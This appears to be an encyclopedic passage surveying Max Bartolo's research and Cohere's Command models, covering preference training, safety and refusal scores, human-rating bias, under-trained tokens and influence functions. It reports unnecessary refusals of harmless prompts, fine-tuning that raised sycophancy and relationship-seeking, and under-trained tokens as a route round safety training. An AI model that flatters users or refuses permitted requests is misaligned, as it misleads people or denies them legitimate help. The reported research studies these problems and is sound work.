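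Models performed best when they gave the better answers a middling probability. Those that gave them a very high probability recalled facts more accurately but varied their writing less and did worse on open-ended prompts. A large gap in probability between the better and worse answers did not guarantee good results. With DPO and one of the other methods, performance could fall after about 1,000 training steps even as the gap grew. Answer length did not explain the pattern, since its correlation with the probability of the better answers was weak and not statistically significant.

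A curve fitted the relation between probability and performance with about 25% less error than a straight line. A curve of this kind can never fit worse than a line, so the lower error is only modest support. The plots of performance during training are better evidence.

Shi and colleagues also looked for signs that training had gone too far. At each step they examined the model's ten most probable next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At first the probabilities usually became more even, which made the writing more varied. With DPO, performance often began to fall at about the point where this trend reversed and probability became concentrated on a few tokens, sometimes unsuitable ones. With the third method, hinge loss, the ten tokens together lost probability to the thousands of others, and the output became more random. A developer could monitor both signs and stop training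 early.

The team expected other language models to behave the same way because their designs are similar, but they tested only two models, both from one family. A reward model scored the answers, so the results depend on how well its scores match human preferences.

### Safety and unnecessary refusals

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may start to refuse harmless ones. Cohere found that supervised fine-tuning was the more efficient way to make Command A safer, while preference training was crucial for limiting unnecessary refusals. The safety team combined the two methods. Polishing, which came afterward, had the largest effect on both safety and unnecessary refusals.

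To measure safety, Cohere gave models prompts intended to draw out harmful content and used a language model to judge whether each response was safe. The first five columns below give the percentage of safe responses, so higher is better. The last two give the percentage of harmless prompts that each model refused, so lower is better. The first of these uses XSTest, a public test, and the second uses Cohere's own test.

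| Model | Misinformation | Self-harm | Child sexual abuse | Sexual content | Violence and hate | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 67.9 | 61.2 | 87.5 | 63.1 | 89.7 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Command R+ (updated) | 42.3 | 21.9 | 45.9 | 5.1 | 47.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.9 | 90.4 | 98.5 | 94.4 | 93.1 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 69.9 | 33.7 | 95.5 | 84.4 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
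| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.5 | 60.3 | 86.3 | 91.6 | 90.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.0 | 42.5 | 63.0 | 6.7 | 61.8 | 1.2 | 3.5 |

Command A was far safer than its predecessor, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better in all five safety categories. Cohere reported overall safety scores of 80.0% for Claude, 71.4% for Qwen and 70.4% for Command A. Qwen also refused fewer harmless prompts than Command A. Cohere describes the overall score as an equal average of the categories, but the category scores average 90.7% for Claude and 73.9% for Command A. Using these averages doesn't change the ranking, but it widens Claude's lead over Command A from about 10 points to 17.

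In a second test, a panel of LLM judges compared two models' responses to the same prompt. When both responses were equally safe, the judges chose the better-written or more useful one, so the test measures a mixture of safety and helpfulness. The panel agreed with human judges 77.7% of the time. Command A beat every large competitor, and Claude won only 26.4% of its comparisons. Cohere says this is because Claude often gave a vague refusal where Command A engaged with the subject.

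Cohere built its internal refusal test by having people look for weaknesses in the updated Command R+, and acknowledged that this makes the test especially hard for Command A. Sam Bowman had raised the same problem with adversarial benchmarks at the 2022 workshop. This bias does not affect XSTest, where Qwen still refused less often than Command A.

Command R7B did worse, with an overall safety score of 58.2%, compared with 87.3% for Google's Gemma 2 9B. However, Gemma refused 24.1% of the harmless prompts in the internal test, compared with 11.8% for Command R7B.

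### Bartolo's part and the later models

The Command A report lists Bartolo among more than 200 authors in alphabetical order, without giving his role. No source credits him personally with the expert system, the mergers, the reward model or the safety policy. His part in the two research papers is easier to establish because each has only five or six authors. He is third on the critiques paper and last on the over-optimisation paper, a position that often goes to a senior researcher. The first author of each paper did the work as an intern at Cohere.

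Cohere released Command A Reasoning, which also has 111 billion parameters, in August 2025. VentureBeat described it as suited to businesses with large document collections and long email chains. Cohere reported that the model did better than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a version of DeepSeek-R1 on tests that included tool use and research tasks, according to The Decoder's *Cohere unveils Command A Reasoning, a model for enterprise research and workflows*. In April 2026, Cohere still recommended Command A Reasoning, Command A and Command R7B to users of the chat models it was withdrawing (*Retirement of Embed v2.0 and Aya Expanse / Vision 8B*).

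Cohere (2026) released Command A+ on 20 May 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, unlike the public licence for Command A's parameters. The model handles 48 languages and combines text, images and reasoning. It has 218 billion parameters but uses only 25 billion at a time, because it is a mixture of experts. The experts are 128 small networks inside one model, of which eight are active at a time along with one that is always on. They are unrelated to the six separately trained models that Cohere merged for Command A, and may not correspond to recognisable skills. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) describes a pre-registered experiment on Command A+ in which most of the experts' apparent specialisation disappeared under a causal test.

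Cohere called Command A+ the last model in the Command A family. Its later 30-billion-parameter coding model, introduced in *North Mini Code*, carries the North name instead. In early December 2026, Cohere still listed Command as its line of generative language models. It is unclear whether Bartolo worked on Command A Reasoning or Command A+, or whether Cohere credits him on either.

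## Research and public views on human feedback, robustness and reasoning

Alongside his work on Command, Bartolo co-wrote two studies on the people who rate language models' answers, one on the models' vocabulary, and one on the documents they learn from. He discussed all but the vocabulary study in an 83-minute interview with Machine Learning Street Talk in March 2025, which also covered adversarial examples, dynamic benchmarks and how Cohere builds its models. The episode's chapter titles do not mention catastrophic risk or regulation, though either could have come up.

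### What a single rating misses

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo asked which faults people consider when they give an answer a single overall score. They listed ten types of error: harmful content, bad grammar, claiming abilities a chatbot lacks, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting material in the request, and self-contradiction.

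Four models, two of them Cohere's, wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of paid workers marked which errors each text contained. A second group rated each text's quality from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important. The study covered 900 texts, including some by human writers.

To connect the two sets of judgements, the team fitted this formula:

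score = b₀ − b₁e₁ − b₂e₂ − … − b₁₀e₁₀

Here eₖ is normally 1 if workers found error k in the text and 0 if they did not, and the weight bₖ is the number of points the error takes off the score. The fitting method, Lasso regression, penalises large weights, so an error that barely helps predict the score gets a weight of exactly zero.

Refusals lowered ratings the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered them much less, so a model could raise its ratings more by answering every question than by answering correctly. Four types of error had no weight, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of texts, so the result doesn't show that people are indifferent to harmful content or bad grammar.

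Asking about each error separately did not fully solve the problem. As an attention check, the researchers included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers correctly rated these lower more than 97% of the time. But they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt. Hosking and his co-authors suspected that workers formed a quick impression of an answer and then judged its details accordingly.

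A second experiment tested the effect of tone. The three researchers used hidden instructions to make the models write assertively or cautiously, or in complex or simple language. Workers judged 1,500 of these answers, and the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each error type. Workers missed factual errors overall, but missed more when the answer was assertive and fewer when it was cautious. Complex language had no significant effect on how many factual errors they reported.

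The cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be false. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in them than in answers written without special instructions, but workers reported more. This opposite result is strong evidence of bias. Its main weakness is that the researchers set the standard of accuracy and also designed the experiment. The cautious instructions also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the main analysis left refusals out.

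If people prefer confident answers, training on their preferences may make a model sound more confident without making it more accurate. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, though this does not show which caused the other. At the same level of quality, Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat was more assertive than the other models, and Cohere's Command 52B seemed the most "humble". Meta had trained Llama 2 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, while Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores. Hosking and colleagues called this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways. Two of the three authors worked for Cohere, which is another reason for an independent test.

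### Whose preferences a model learns

Even accurate raters can disagree about what makes a good answer. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected the preferences of 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. They recruited 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States to match census figures for age, sex and ethnicity, and spread the rest across other regions. Bartolo advised on the analysis and helped annotate the data by hand.

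Participants first completed a survey about themselves and how they thought a model should behave. They then each held about six conversations on Dynabench: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. A participant might ask about abortion, for example, and receive answers from four of the project's 21 models. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the system recorded the rating as a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. The project gathered 68,371 ratings from 8,011 conversations.

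Most participants agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful. The average importance scores for these qualities were 86 to 89 out of 100. Participants were divided on whether a model should reflect their own values, for which the average was 54. Different groups tended to raise different subjects. Older people, for instance, asked about elections and travel more often than younger people. But people of very different backgrounds also asked many of the same questions. One cluster of prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven non-religious people. Ratings still differed when the question was the same.

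The researchers ranked the models by the share of time that a random walk among them would spend at each one in the long run. The chance of each step from one model to another depended on how often the second had beaten the first. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since rankings from random samples of 100 participants also varied a lot. Rankings also depended on the subject of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but poorly when people could talk about anything.

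The researchers then simulated a small group choosing its favourite model for everyone. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the wider population liked less, and groups of men tended to choose models that suited other people less well. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction across the whole population was higher than with a representative group, but non-white participants were worse off. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the few answers shown.

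These results show that choosing raters partly means choosing whose preferences count. However, PRISM only partly describes what people around the world want, because its participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. The researchers also asked models to limit answers to 50 words, which made comparisons fairer but less like ordinary use.

### Training on the PRISM ratings

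Two years later, in *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on these preferences produced models that the same people liked better. Bartolo was not an author. In September 2025, 530 participants from 52 countries returned to talk to four models without knowing which was which. Of the participants, 92% said the wishes they had written down in 2023 still reflected their preferences.

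The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B. One version had further training on everyone's ratings, using DPO, which learns from preference pairs without a reward model. A personalised version also learned a code for each participant, consisting of ten lists of numbers that it read before the prompt. Its training minimised

α × (DPO loss with the participant's code) + (1 − α) × (DPO loss with a shared code)

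The number α, between 0 and 1, balances individual tastes against common ones. The fourth model had no extra training but received a description of the participant in its instructions. For some participants, this was a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama. The results were as follows:

| Model | Chosen for its first answer (%) | Rating out of 100, compared with generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on individual preferences | 31.8 | +5.8 |
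| Trained on everyone's preferences | 28.5 | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0 | 0 |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7 | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on everyone's preferences, and tailoring the model to each person added only about 1.5 points. PRISM had suggested that no single model would satisfy everyone, so one might have expected personalisation to help much more. Each participant gave only about 46 ratings on average, so more data or a different method might do better. The poor result for descriptions was largely due to shorter answers.

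The follow-up supports the warning that training can strengthen qualities that people like but that may not serve them well. Both fine-tuned models wrote longer answers, and every extra 100 characters in a first answer raised the odds that a participant would choose it by 57%. On a ten-point scale, fine-tuning also raised sycophancy (flattering users and avoiding disagreement) by 0.50 and attempts to form a personal relationship by 0.63. People rated answers with these traits higher, even after the researchers controlled for length. They rewarded specific, tailored advice even more, so not every trait that training strengthened was bad.

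Fine-tuning made the models slightly less willing to take a clear position, and taking one did not affect ratings out of 100. This is evidence against the idea that preference training generally makes models more assertive. The results do not contradict the earlier finding about errors, because a model can hedge in a confident tone and Kirk and colleagues did not test whether participants noticed false statements. A language model graded the traits, so its biases could also have affected the results.

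### Replacing human raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers increasingly use language models to simulate them. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o played each participant, using their demographic details and written wishes. Its average rankings of the four models closely matched those of the real participants, with correlations of at least 0.98. It was much worse at predicting individuals, picking a participant's favourite only 40.1% of the time after reading their actual conversations and 32.3% when it held its own. Guessing would give 25%. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time, so human inconsistency alone does not explain GPT-4o's low accuracy.

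Bartolo has also worked on LLM judges. CSAuthors lists a January 2025 paper of his on Atla Selene Mini, a model built to evaluate other models. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), he and his co-authors found that LLM judges' scores can be inflated.

He also co-authored the March 2025 paper that introduced version 1.0 of AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark for AI risk and reliability. The benchmark measures how well chat systems avoid giving unsafe answers to prompts designed to elicit them.

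### Words that a model has barely seen

A single unusual word can make a model fail, even without a hostile user. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) studied such words in models' vocabularies. A separate program, the tokenizer, divides a model's text into tokens, usually by byte-pair encoding, which starts with small units and repeatedly joins neighbouring pairs that often occur together. For example, it might join "l" and "o" to make "lo", then "lo" and "w" to make "low".

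Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, and often from different text. A string can therefore be common enough to become a token but almost absent from the model's training data. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which gave the paper its name. The model learns little or nothing about such a token and may produce garbled or invented text when one appears in its input. These tokens also waste space in the vocabulary, and an attacker might use them to get around a model's safety training.

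Land and Bartolo found them by inspecting the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. In many models, training repeatedly shrinks input embeddings towards zero and otherwise changes them only when their tokens appear in the text. An input embedding close to zero therefore suggests that its token rarely or never appeared in training.

Some models use the same embeddings to read and write tokens, and these need another test. Whenever a model predicts the next token, training lowers the probability of the wrong ones. Tokens that are never the right answer all get much the same adjustment, so their embeddings end up pointing in similar directions. The researchers averaged the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, giving a reference u, and measured how far the embedding e of every other token pointed away from it:

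distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

Suppose u is (4, 3). A token with the embedding (3, 4) has a cosine distance of 1 − 24/25, or 0.04, while one with (3, −4) has a distance of 1. The first token is much more likely to be under-trained. Real embeddings have far more numbers, but the calculation is the same.

The researchers then took the most suspicious 2% of tokens and gave the model repetitive prompts that would normally make it produce each one. If the model still gave a token a probability below 1%, they counted it as confirmed. The table gives results for some of the models.

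| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Command R | 255,029 | 5,012 | 306 |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |

The first two rows show the effect of training a model on different text from its tokenizer. GPT-NeoX and OLMo use the same tokenizer, but GPT-NeoX was trained on the text used to build it, while OLMo was trained on other text and had many more bad tokens. A single document can be enough to cause the problem. In StarCoder2, a programming model, several long tokens came from one file that repeated a string of dummy Latin text.

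OLMo's developers had published its training data, so Land and Bartolo could check their method against how often each token had appeared. The two matched closely, and the top 2% contained more than 90% of the tokens that failed the repetition test. They also found faults in Cohere's models, including more than 1,400 emoji tokens that ordinary text could never produce. Their reports led to fixes in Gemma's tokenizer and in a program for extracting text from Wikipedia.

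The method needs access to a model's parameters, and the study covered only tokenizers that use byte-pair encoding. For closed models, the researchers had to guess likely tokens and ask the model to repeat them. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed to repeat many of them. The counts apply to models from 2024 and earlier, but developers can use the same checks on a small training run before they pay for a full one.

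### Tracing reasoning to its sources

A model that answers 21 when asked for (7 − 4) × 7 may have memorised the answer or learned how to do such calculations. Benchmarks cannot easily distinguish the two because training data often contains benchmark questions. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues looked for the training documents that had most affected a model's answers. Bartolo was the last of the ten authors.

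The direct way to measure a document's effect would be to remove it, train the model again and compare the results. Doing this for millions of documents is impossible, so the team estimated the effect with an influence function:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L

∇L describes how the model's error on the document changes with its parameters, and ∇f does the same for the log-probability of the answer. H measures how sharply the overall training error curves, which determines how far a small change in the data would move the parameters. If a model has one parameter, and ∇f is 3, ∇L is −0.4 and H is 2, the influence is −3 × (−0.4) / 2 = 0.6. It is positive because learning more from the document would make the answer more probable.

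For a model with billions of parameters, H is far too large to calculate, so the team approximated it. They also divided each score by the answer's information content, −log p, to make the scores comparable across answers of different lengths and probabilities. As a check, they removed influential examples from a fine-tuning dataset and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of examples at random.

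The main experiment used versions of Command R with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, the team chose 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions and scored 5 million documents from the pre-training data. The reasoning questions involved doing two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line, or solving simple equations.

Documents that influenced one slope question tended to influence other slope questions, even when the numbers were different. The same was true within most of the other reasoning tasks, but not for most factual questions. Among the 500 most influential documents, the team found the answer to 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The influential documents for these questions often explained a method instead of giving the answer. For all 20 slope questions,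 the larger model's top 100 documents included a formula or code for calculating a slope. Individual documents usually influenced reasoning answers less than factual ones.

Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned procedures from many examples rather than simply looking up answers. If this is right, developers may not need training data for every problem and could concentrate on material that demonstrates methods. Programming text might be especially useful. Documents from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange appeared among the most influential ten times as often as expected by chance. But code was also over-represented among the documents that made correct reasoning less likely, so adding more might not always help.

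The most serious objection is that the 5 million documents were only a small sample of the pre-training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample that contained the answers. The researchers replied that the sample contained some answers, and these had little influence. Their reply is fairly convincing for arithmetic, where they found answers to individual steps for 13 of 20 questions in documents outside the 500 most influential. It is weaker for slopes and equations, where they found answers to only three steps. For those tasks, the shared influence across questions is better evidence, especially as it mostly disappeared when the team used similar-looking questions that required no reasoning.

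The researchers also left out fine-tuning data and held fixed the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. The problems they tested models on were very easy by 2026 standards. They did not claim that models never retrieve memorised solutions, and they accepted earlier evidence that models reason better about the kinds of problems that are common in their training data.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) explores the idea that models can learn methods separately from facts. It trained models on abstract, algorithmic data before ordinary text, code or mathematics, and found that this improved the later training. "Procedural" here refers to artificial exercises, whereas the 2024 study examined explanations and worked solutions in ordinary documents. The newer result makes it more plausible that models can learn general methods from data, but the paper did not test whether the Command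 models did so.
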